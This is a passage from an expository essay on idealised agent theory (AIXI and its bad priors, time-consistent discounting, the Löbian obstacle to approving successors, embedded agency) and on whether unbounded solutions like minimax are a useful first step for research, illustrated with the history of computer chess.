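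By construction, no agent earns a higher average reward than AIXI over all computable environments, weighted in this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore describes AIXI as the upper bound of a measure of intelligence, but the measure is this same average. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recount a less trivial result about learning. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own behaviour converges to the true value, though this does not extend to actions that AIXI never takes.

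AIXI also needs more than unlimited time. To compute the weights, a machine would have to know which programs print the observed percepts, but some programs run forever without printing anything further, and no general method can identify them. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm" because it is only *limit-computable*, meaning that a program could print guesses at the right action that eventually stop changing, but nobody could tell when they had stopped. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) showed that even this holds only for a version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, because the guesses may alternate forever if two actions are exactly tied.

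### What a bad prior can do

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the weights also depend on it. For pure prediction this hardly matters. A translator of fixed length turns programs for one universal computer into programs for another, so changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Their main example, the *dogmatic prior*, makes AIXI follow almost any policy somebody chooses for it, such as doing nothing. The construction has three steps:

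1. Take AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments, and choose a policy that a computer can carry out.
2. Define a new environment that gives the same percepts as the mixture while the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 forever after the first deviation.
3. Give the new environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2.

Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate prior for AIXI. If ε is 0.1, the agent gives the threatening environment a probability of about 91%. If the highest possible reward is 1, deviating is then worth at most about 0.09, so the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.1. Experience never corrects the belief, because the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture look identical to an agent that obeys.

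In one of Leike and Hutter's cases, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy it follows gets every third bit right. AIXI could average 1/3 per bit forever, although tossing a coin would average 1/2. Like a pure predictor, AIXI sees the correct bit whatever it guesses, but it never deviates from the policy and so never learns that the punishment it expects for deviating would not happen.

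The result undermines most of the claims that AIXI is optimal. If AIXI's prior is based on one computer and the weights in the intelligence measure on another, AIXI can score close to the lowest possible value, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the highest. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so having this property does not set AIXI apart. Wherever a rival first departs from a given policy, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the given policy's choice and 0 forever after the rival's.

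Requiring short translators between the chosen computer and an ordinary one would rule out some strange computers and the bad priors they produce, but not the dogmatic prior. It would exclude, for example, a prior that makes all actions look equally good to an agent with a lifetime of *m* steps, because its translator needs *m* bits in one direction. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, the translator in one direction takes only four bits, and the other translator is short if the ordinary computer and the policy are easy to describe. Somebody would also still have to choose the ordinary computer.

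More exploration helps, whichever computer defines the prior. The agent BayesExp adds exploratory actions to AIXI's, and its average shortfall from the best attainable value falls to zero in every computable environment. However, it takes actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. An agent can also bring its average shortfall to zero by entering a trap, because the best attainable value inside the trap is low. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were real.

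Minimax has none of these problems in chess, because a player who knows the rules can examine the consequences of a terrible move without playing it.

### Two approximations of AIXI

Hutter's own computable version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per turn. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its value. AIXI*tl* searches for a proof that a program never overestimates the value it can achieve, and discards the program if it finds none. On each turn it takes the action of the remaining program with the highest estimate. Hutter showed that it does at least as well as any other program within the same limits whose estimates have such a proof.

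AIXI*tl* therefore rejects good programs that lack a proof. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a *Gödel prior* under which AIXI*tl* never takes any action, because no program can pass the proof check. AIXI*tl* also still needs far too much computation to run. Each turn takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps, and 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹ for programs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text.

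Veness and colleagues built a version of AIXI that runs on ordinary hardware, described in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). They replaced both of the parts that make AIXI impossible to run. The agent considers models in which the next bit depends only on a limited number of recent bits, rather than all programs, and gives simpler models more weight. *Context-tree weighting* computes this mixture efficiently. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, calls the result a mixture over Markov models up to some finite order. The agent also uses Monte Carlo tree search on percepts sampled from the mixture, rather than full expectimax. Among other tasks, the agent learned noughts and crosses from its score alone, against an opponent who moved at random.

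The limited memory of these models matters most when an old observation determines the right action. Suppose a door opens only with a code that the agent saw 200 bits ago, and the models use only the last 100 bits. More search time won't help, because no model in the mixture connects the code with the door. The agent also has the weaknesses of sampling, such as overlooking a short forced loss.

### Putting a decision off forever

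An agent that runs minimax or AIXI in full completes the same calculation at every step, so it acts as it planned. An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead may not follow its plan, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show in *Time Consistent Discounting* how badly it can fail.

Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* gives a reward of 1 − 1/(*t* + 1). An agent that looks two steps ahead compares pressing now with pressing at the next step. At step 1 it compares 1/2 with 2/3 and waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. Waiting looks better at every step, so the agent never presses the button and gets 0. An agent with the instruction "press at step 9" gets 0.9.

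Looking further ahead does not solve the problem. An agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead always plans to press at the end of its lookahead, which stays 1,000 steps away, so it never presses. Without discounting, there is also no best policy, because pressing one step later always gives a higher reward and never pressing gives none. The rewards approach 1 but never reach it.

*Discounting* gives later rewards less weight. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, pressing is worth 0.45 at step 1, 0.540 at step 2, 0.547 at step 3 and 0.525 at step 4, so the best plan is to press at step 3. Pressing is still the best choice when step 3 arrives, because the two steps that have passed changed all the remaining values by the same factor.

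Lattimore and Hutter prove that this is exactly what consistent planning requires. Let *d*ₜᵏ be the weight that the agent gives at step *k* to a reward at step *t*. The agent's plans agree over time in every environment if and only if, for each *k*, there is a number αₖ such that

*d*ₜᵏ = αₖ*d*ₜ¹ for all *t* ≥ *k*.

The agent may rescale the weights of all future rewards as it gets older, but it may not change their proportions. The two-step agent breaks this rule because it gives steps 2 and 3 the weights 1 and 0 at step 1, but gives both of them 1 at step 2. An agent that always ignores rewards after a fixed date obeys the rule. If the last step it counts is step 9, it waits until then, presses and earns 0.9. If the weights depend only on the length of the delay, the agent is consistent only when it discounts by a constant factor per step, as in the example with 0.9. Many people break the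 rule. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

Whether a best policy exists is a separate question. Lattimore and Hutter assume that, for each policy, the reward it can still expect after step *t* shrinks to zero as *t* grows, which isn't quite enough to guarantee a best policy. In the undiscounted button game, each policy that presses has nothing left to earn afterwards and the policy that never presses earns nothing, so the condition holds although no best policy exists. The expected remaining reward has to shrink uniformly across policies, as it does whenever the discount weights have a finite sum.

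An agent that knows it is inconsistent can do better by treating its later selves as other players. In the button game, suppose the two-step agent knows that it presses at even steps and waits at odd ones. At step 1 it waits, because it expects the 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it knows that it would not press at step 3, so waiting gains nothing within its two steps, and it presses. This pattern is an equilibrium between the selves. Pressing at odd steps is another, but it yields only 1/2, and Lattimore and Hutter note that the theory does not specify in general how the selves should agree on one.

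A chess program with a fixed search depth has the same kind of moving lookahead as the two-step agent. Lattimore and Hutter observe that such programs rarely have serious problems, presumably because few games reward delay in this way. They also prove that slightly inconsistent weights, such as those caused by rounding errors, do little harm.

### Approving a successor

An agent's later decisions may also come from a different program, if the agent rewrites itself or builds another agent to carry on its work. An agent that checks its successor by simulating it exactly must hold the successor's whole program and memory, so it must be larger than the successor. Exact simulation therefore cannot explain how an agent could have good reason to build something more capable than itself.

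Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew what it was searching for. Similarly, an agent might approve a successor by proving something general about how the successor chooses, without knowing what it will choose. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 MIRI report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, discusses how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself.

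Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found in 2013 that the most direct approach fails. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in a formal system *T* that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule on a faster computer.

1. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will find proofs that the agent has not found.
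2. The agent does know that the successor will act only if *T* proves the action safe.
3. To approve the successor, the agent must get from "*T* proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", whatever the action turns out to be.
4. The agent reasons in *T*, so *T* must prove the statement "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true" for every such *S*.
5. By Löb's theorem, which also causes the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, *T* can prove this only for an *S* that it can prove anyway. If *T* proved it for every *S*, it would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.
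6. If *T* does not prove false statements, the agent therefore cannot approve the successor.

This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent relies on *T* whenever it acts, yet it can't justify relying on another agent that uses *T* in the same way. Its own later self is such an agent, so it can't even justify leaving itself unchanged.

One remedy is to give the successor a weaker system, since *T* can often prove that a weaker system makes no mistakes. But the successor must then give its own successor a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the last, even though the aim was to explain how agents could build better agents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described technical ways to keep the same system in every generation, but they did not think these resolved the underlying puzzle.

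Making it easier to trust a successor can cause the opposite failure. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that, in one model based on formal logic, simple approaches run into either the Löbian obstacle or the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent must make sure somebody eventually presses a button. It reasons that its successor will act only after proving that somebody will press the button, so it can safely leave the job to the successor. The successor reasons the same way about the next agent, and nobody ever presses the button. The two-step agent also never pressed its button, but because its lookahead moved forward at every step, whereas these agents rely on a proof that each expects the next to have.

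Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this to look for properties that *tile*, meaning that an agent with these properties has no motive to change them later. They study *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

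Their simplest theorem covers an agent that picks its whole policy at once. It assumes that results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks. Any policy that includes rewriting the agent then has a counterpart that behaves identically without the rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision.

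They therefore turn to an agent that decides each action separately, which can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, the agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red on the other occasion, it will press red both times and get only $5, so it would have a good reason to rewrite itself.

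Demski and colleagues' best result rules out such cases by assumption. It shows that an agent that knows which rule it will use later, but not which actions the rule will select, does not strictly prefer any rewriting that changes a single later choice. The theorem also requires the agent to value its unknown later choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best one. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. Unlike a player with a full game tree, a bounded player doesn't know this, so the theorem assumes away much of the difficulty it was meant to address.

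They hope to replace this assumption with probabilities from a logical inductor. But a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so an updateless agent, which sticks to what it would have wanted at the start, may commit itself to nonsense. They conjecture that extra conditions on the probabilities would solve this, but have no proof.

A successor also needs the right goals. Everitt and colleagues (2016) argue in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current goals. For example, an agent that collects stamps might be able to change its goal to collecting grains of sand. The change would score well under the new goal, because sand is plentiful, but badly under the current one, because the agent would stop collecting stamps.

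### An agent inside its environment

AIXI does not account for such changes because its formula treats the agent as separate from the environment. Each program *q* receives actions and returns percepts, and nothing *q* does can alter how AIXI chooses. If an action would drop a weight on the computer running the agent, the formula still maximizes over the agent's later actions as if the agent would be there to choose them.

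Demski and Garrabrant say the difference is that an agent inside its world must optimise something that is not of type "function". AIXI's environment is a function that gives a result for every possible sequence of actions, so there is always an answer to what another action would have led to. When an agent is part of the world, its action is one more event that the world produces.

AIXI's hypotheses also exclude any world that contains AIXI, because they include only computable environments and such a world is not computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* notes that Bayesian agents typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses, so the results about AIXI do not cover a game between two AIXI agents. Computable versions have the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent that considers every environment up to some limit on computation usually exceeds that limit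 itself, just as an agent that simulates its successor must be larger than the successor.

One theoretical way around this uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. Because a program could try to do the opposite of whatever the device predicts, the device may answer such questions at random. Leike's thesis uses the oracle to construct a class of environments large enough to include the agents that reason about the class. Agents that use Thompson sampling over this class learn to play close to an equilibrium with each other. This allows agents to model one another, but it still assumes that nothing in the environment, such as a falling weight, can destroy them.

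*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends AIXI in another direction, to agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts and so are uncertain about themselves as part of the world. This matters when an agent meets others that run similar programs. In Halpern and Pass's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets −5. An agent that has learned that the other player matches its choice with probability *p* expects 8*p* − 5 from cooperating and 5 − 8*p* from defecting, so it cooperates if *p* is above 5/8. An agent that treats the other player's choice as fixed always defects.

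Whether this is an improvement depends on an old dispute in decision theory. The agent's choice is evidence about what the other player will do but does not cause it, and some philosophers hold that an agent should consider only the effects of its choice.

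## Whether an unbounded solution is a useful first step

Many researchers who study agents inside their environments begin by asking what such an agent should do with unlimited computation, although nobody could run the resulting procedure. They usually defend this method by citing the history of computer chess.

### From Poe to Deep Blue

In April 1836, Edgar Allan Poe published an essay in the Southern Literary Messenger about the Turk, a chess-playing figure that the showman Johann Mälzel exhibited as a machine. Poe correctly concluded that a hidden person chose the moves, but partly because he believed no machine could play chess. In a passage that History of Information reproduces, he compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that a machine can carry out a calculation because the data determine each step in turn. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows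 upon any one other", and the opponent's free choices would interrupt even a fixed sequence of moves.

Poe wrongly thought that a machine would need a fixed sequence of steps. The rules leave each player a choice, but a strategy specifies a move in advance for every position, including those the opponent creates. To follow a strategy, a machine must select its next operation based on the result of an earlier one. According to History of Information, Babbage later designed this feature into his Analytical Engine.

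Poe also argued that the Turk could not be a pure machine because it sometimes lost. A pure machine "would always win", he wrote, because making a machine win every game is no harder in principle than making it win one. Shannon called this a non sequitur. But Poe's claim was only about the principle, and there he was nearly right, since a full search and a three-ply search combine values by the same rule, although even a full search cannot win every game if perfect play leads to a draw. He overlooked how much more work a full search takes.

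In 1950, Shannon estimated how much computation perfect chess would require. With about 30 legal moves per position, one turn by each side gives roughly 10³ possibilities, so a game of 40 turns gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that a machine examining one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. A dictionary listing the right move for every position would need about 10⁴³ entries. He therefore considered perfect play impractical. He considered merely legal play trivial, so he aimed for skilful play.

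Both of Shannon's proposals kept the alternating maximum and minimum of the full search. A *type A* program searches every line to a fixed depth. A *type B* program discards unpromising moves and follows forcing lines until the position is quiet. Shannon preferred type B because a type A program looking three turns ahead would have to evaluate about 10⁹ positions, which would take over 16 minutes at one per microsecond.

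Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* says that early programmers shared Shannon's preference for type B programs, but that type A programs became stronger in the 1970s. Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy* attributes their success largely to alpha-beta pruning. In the best case, pruning reduces Shannon's 10⁹ evaluations to about 54,000, which would take a twentieth of a second. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. Shannon got the rule for combining values from the full search, but he could not tell from it which approximation would work best.

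### The argument for starting with unlimited computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a general lesson from this history. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If people cannot solve a problem with unlimited computation, they cannot solve it with less.
2. If they cannot even state a program that would solve it in principle, they are confused about what kind of work the solution requires.
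3. They should therefore look for an unbounded solution first.

A program that works on a small computer also works on a large one, which can leave its extra capacity unused, so any problem that can be solved with limited computing power can also be solved with unlimited computing power. *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) describes solving the unbounded version first as *problem relaxation*, which means removing a constraint, solving the easier problem and using that solution to help with the original one. Any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem can't be harder.

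This holds only if the problem otherwise stays the same. Stockfish solves the problem of beating the best human players, and would still solve it on a larger computer, but it does not solve the problem of playing perfect chess. The extra computation must also go only to the player solving the problem, because giving both players more can make the problem harder for each of them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, limited memory can help the players cooperate.

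Poe's essay supports the second premise, because he denied that a chess-playing machine was possible and did not know how a machine could choose a move. But knowing about game trees might not have been enough. Yudkowsky suggests that Shannon found the solution more easily mainly because Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others had since worked out what computation is.

Torres y Quevedo's endgame machine is harder to reconcile with the premise, because he built it long before anyone published a program for perfect chess. He understood one ending well enough to mechanise it without a general theory of search.

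People can state an unbounded solution to a problem and still understand very little about it. For example, Russell and Subramanian pose the problem of finding the best chess program for a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. With unlimited computation, a designer could test every possible program against a specified population of opponents and keep the winner. The procedure is complete, but the designer could follow it without learning why the winner plays well.

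*MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015) uses a similar procedure for computer vision. An indestructible box presents pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. A program that works like AIXI, with some limit on the complexity of its hypotheses, would learn to answer very well without needing the concepts of an edge or a shadow.

Soares contrasts this with a computer the size of Jupiter whose task is to make as much diamond as possible. No box supplies a score, so the program has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the diamonds they form. A hypothesis that only predicts the next observation doesn't show where the atoms are. The program must also keep the same goal if it discovers that atoms are made of smaller particles. Soares concludes that nobody knows how to solve this even by brute force. His test therefore distinguishes problems we could solve with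 enough computing power from problems we couldn't, even when the brute-force solution explains little.

Step 3 needs two more premises, that the unbounded solution is easier to find and that it helps people find one they can run. Donald Hobson, replying to Wentworth, gave reasons to expect both. Good finite algorithms often approach a simple procedure as computation grows, and the simple procedure is often easier to discover. For example, brute-force search is simpler than the method that trains neural networks.

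Games provide some support for Hobson's view. Alpha-beta pruning and endgame tables compute minimax values exactly, so their inventors needed to know how those values are defined. UCT, however, came from problems about slot machines, and modern evaluation functions came from training on games.

Soares gives further examples from outside games. Church and Turing developed a theory of computation before anyone had built a modern computer, and Andrey Kolmogorov put probability theory on firm foundations. Soares also reports that the founders of Google DeepMind counted the completion of Shane Legg's thesis on the theory behind AIXI as one of four signs that it was time to work on general AI. These examples are all successes, though, and a fair test would also count attempts at foundations that produced nothing useful.

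### Solutions that leave out the hard part

Yudkowsky himself warns that an unbounded solution can assume away the difficulty it was meant to explain. His example is an agent that approves a successor by simulating it exactly, which rules out a successor more capable than the agent. He treats a paper that is too easy to write as a warning sign. The remedy is to state what the solution left out and make it a requirement for the next attempt.

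By this standard, minimax is a good unbounded solution to the problem of perfect play, but a poor one to the problem of how a limited player should treat a stronger opponent. The second problem doesn't arise for a player who can search the full game tree, as Ngo noticed when he tried to value positions according to the opponent's choices.

Somebody can also write a formula that leaves the difficult part undefined. Suppose they extend AIXI to an agent that might drop an anvil on its own head, and write its total value as the expected reward plus a term *U* for everything its actions might do to its own hardware. Unless they specify how to compute *U*, nobody can turn the formula into a program, even for an unlimited computer. Similarly, Ngo says what his conditional value should measure but not how to calculate it.

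Yudkowsky also warns that mistakes in an unbounded program may go unnoticed because nobody can run it. Mathematical proof is the main safeguard, but proofs can contain mistakes too. Zermelo's flawed argument about the length of a forced win stood for 14 years before König found the gap.

### Whether limited agents face a different problem

Ngo's list of good chess habits suggests that approximating minimax is only part of what a limited player has to do. The player also has to decide when to be suspicious, how long to think and how far to rely on an opponent's mistakes. A full game tree provides no rule for these decisions.

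One commenter on *MIRI's Approach* made a similar objection to Soares's diamond problem. The commenter argued that only an agent with one complete model of the world would face the question of what happens when the "true" model contains no carbon atoms. A limited agent would switch between rough and detailed models as needed. Its designers would instead have to make sure that "carbon atom" referred to the same thing in each model, and experiments might help them do that.

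Defenders of unbounded analysis can reply that people may use unlimited computation to study an agent whose own computation is limited. Bounded optimality does this in the 8-megabyte example, where the designer has unlimited computation but the program does not. The objection therefore applies to using minimax as the ideal for every chess problem, but not to unbounded analysis in general.

### Systems that came before the theory

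Jacob Cannell, another commenter on Soares's post, thought the search for exact solutions belonged to an older kind of computer science. He compared machine learning with computer graphics, where programmers combine many special-purpose approximations and judge them by experiment. He also thought that starting with unlimited computation could mislead people. For example, someone trying to simulate an infinite universe might look for ways to use more computing power, when the practical solution is to compute only the parts an observer will see.

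Soares replied that he did not expect exact answers to most of the problems he studied. He pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Judea Pearl and others later showed how to represent uncertain knowledge as networks of probabilities, a general method that replaced many of those rules. Before that work, the systems' designers could have decided that special cases were unavoidable.

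Cannell answered that Pearl's networks had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them almost everywhere. He named Go programs among the remaining exceptions. Less than a year later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks and Monte Carlo tree search to beat the leading professional Lee Sedol, although nobody had first produced a theory of what the networks should learn about Go.

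This history makes it hard to argue that people need an unbounded theory before they can build a capable system. But Soares was mainly concerned with how anyone could be confident that a system would work in conditions its developers had not tested. He described a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the resulting circuits used tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified the signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own, so it would have failed in a room without a computer.

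KataGo's trouble with rings of stones is a similar case. Game theory provided the right standard, exploitability, but researchers had to find the weakness by experiment.

### Whether intelligence has a simple ideal

*Something like realism about rationality* records that Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, when he challenged the method on more general grounds. Realists in this sense expect intelligence to be more like momentum, which physicists define with a short equation, than like evolutionary fitness, which depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence might be more like fitness, in which case a simple ideal would reveal little about how real agents reason. He did not consider AIXI a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, for the same reason that he did not consider physics a simple and powerful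 description of biology.

People on both sides have disagreed about exactly what is in dispute. Ngo later said the core question was how much people can learn about the AI systems they are worried about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. He has since come to hold a view close to the one he criticised.

Chess shows that an unbounded solution can be simple to state while the bounded problem remains hard. The minimax value can be defined in three lines, but Ruoss and colleagues used a model with 270 million parameters to approximate good play without search. The definition specifies exactly what an evaluation function should estimate, but not which features of a position to use.

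### Treating computation as cheap

Wentworth defends infinite-compute arguments by comparing research to planning a road trip. A driver crossing the United States doesn't start by looking for petrol stations, because they are common, but the driver of an electric car may have to plan the whole route around charging points. Computing power and data are becoming more plentiful, so he argues that researchers should first work on the problems that would remain if both were unlimited.

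John Maxwell replied that some failures appear only with unlimited computation. Researchers have suggested, for example, that a predictor which considers every possible program might be influenced by hypothetical agents inside some of those programs. Nobody expects to run such a predictor, so it is unclear how much this matters. Wentworth agreed that a problem is still easy if people can avoid the trouble with one unlimited algorithm by choosing another. A problem is a good candidate for being hard only if nobody knows any way to solve it, even with unlimited computation.

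Minimax may never complete the win from a winning position, which is the kind of failure Maxwell describes. A small change to the payoffs fixes this, so the problem is not a hard one by Wentworth's test.

But chess also shows that assuming cheap computing power is different from assuming unlimited computing power. Even in the best case for alpha-beta pruning, a computer that examines 10¹⁸ positions a second would have to double in speed about 171 times to search the whole game in one year. Wentworth's test would classify perfect chess as easy, although no foreseeable growth in computing power would make this search practical. The test works best for problems where the computation needed grows slowly enough that better hardware could eventually handle it.

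### Whether an agent should get as close as it can

Even a correct ideal may be a poor target for an agent that cannot reach it. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this for economies in their 1956 *theory of second best*. If an economy cannot meet one condition for the best outcome, meeting the other conditions is in general no longer desirable.

Suppose a train and a bus serve the same route, and the ideal is for each fare to equal the cost of the journey. Each dollar added to a fare drives away two passengers, one of whom switches to the other service. If the train charges *d* dollars above cost and the bus charges *e* dollars above cost, the public and the operators together lose *d*² + *e*² − *de* dollars compared with the ideal. If the train charges $2 too much and nobody can change that, a bus fare equal to cost leaves a loss of $4. Adding $1 to the bus fare reduces the loss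 to $3, because fewer people leave the train for the bus. The best bus fare is therefore higher than the ideal one.

Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics of the second-best theorem from its economic interpretation and extends it to other subjects. But Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the theorem concerns the ideal ratios between quantities that trade off against each other. It also requires that their contributions to the total value do not simply add up. The theorem does not imply that every feature of the best attainable state differs from the ideal.

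Schwarz also gives a simpler reason why an approximation closer to the ideal may be worse. Suppose the ideal value of some quantity is 7, but only values below 6 are attainable. The best attainable value might then be 2 rather than a value just below 6. Search depth in Pearl's board-splitting game is an example. With 12 plies left, an 11-ply search was perfect, but a 1-ply search did better than a 10-ply search.

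The same game also contains something close to a second-best problem. Taking the maximum and minimum is correct when the values at the last ply are exact, but when they were only estimates, product propagation chose correctly more often in deep searches. Losing exact values made the minimax rule undesirable there, even though it could still be used. This is only analogous to the second-best theorem, which assumes quantities that vary continuously. Chess programs, however, usually improve with deeper search, so developers have to find out by experiment which parts of minimax to keep.

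Schwarz thinks the advice to approximate the ideal is easier to defend when people measure closeness by the things that are good in themselves, provided that these goods add up and more of each is always better. For a chess player, that would mean measuring closeness by results, so a player who cannot win every game should still win as many as possible, even if that means searching less like minimax.

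### What approximation preserves

The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that people who cannot reason perfectly about probabilities still benefit from coming closer to doing so. As Jackson explains in *Settling the Unsettled*, Staffel distinguishes goods like a dream job, where the second-best candidate gets nothing, from goods like knowledge of a language, where every improvement helps. Staffel places rationality in the second group.

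One of her arguments uses *Dutch books*, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. A person who gives a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to no rain will pay 60 cents for each of two bets that pay $1 if correct. Exactly one bet pays, so the person loses 20 cents. Lowering both probabilities to 55% reduces the loss to 10 cents, even though they still add up to more than 100%.

A chess program's average score can improve gradually as it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a program plays 40 moves per game, and each move independently has a 99% chance of preserving the minimax value. It will get through 67% of games without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, this rises to 96%. But the program still isn't guaranteed the minimax value if an opponent can steer every game towards one of the remaining mistakes, however rare those mistakes are in ordinary play.

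How much approximation helps also depends on how people measure distance from the ideal. Jackson lists four measures that Staffel considers, including *absolute distance*, the sum of all the errors, and *Chebyshev distance*, the largest single error. Suppose one evaluation function is wrong by 0.01 in each of 1,000 chess positions, while another is exact in 999 of them and rates one lost position as a draw. Their total errors are 10 and 1, so the second is ten times closer by absolute distance. But a player who uses the second may turn a draw into a loss, while a player who uses the first keeps the full guarantee, because its errors are too small to rank a draw above a win or a loss above a draw. For minimax, getting closer to the ideal therefore protects the guarantee only if it reduces the largest error, which nobody can measure across the whole of chess.

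Staffel's theory is *evaluative*, meaning that it offers a way to assess how rational somebody is but no guidance on how to improve. Jackson found this disappointing, because one aim of the book was to give an account of rationality for non-ideal thinkers. Minimax has the same limitation for a player with three minutes left. An endgame table shows afterwards that a move threw away a win, and exploitability measures how far a whole strategy falls short, but neither helps the player decide which line to examine next.

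### Three ways to idealise

In 2007 the philosopher of science Michael Weisberg distinguished three reasons for using an unrealistic model. *Galilean* idealisation simplifies a problem to make it manageable, with the intention of restoring the details later, as when a physicist ignores friction at first. *Minimalist* idealisation keeps only the factors essential to what the model explains. In *multiple-models* idealisation, researchers use several incompatible models because no single one serves all their purposes.

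Yudkowsky's argument mostly treats minimax as a Galilean idealisation, a simplification to understand before adding limits on time and memory. The comparison is slightly odd, because scientists usually simplify a calculation so that they can carry it out. Assuming unlimited computation makes perfect chess easy to describe, but the resulting procedure is impossible to run in practice.

Minimax needs no further detail as a minimalist idealisation. It explains why the value of a chess position depends only on the rules and the position, and adding the players' abilities would obscure this explanation.

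A player who starts without a queen needs a different model of the opponent. Search-contempt assumes that the opponent will overlook good replies, while minimax allows for all of them. These assumptions contradict each other, but Leela can sensibly use search-contempt at queen odds and something closer to minimax in an even game against Stockfish.
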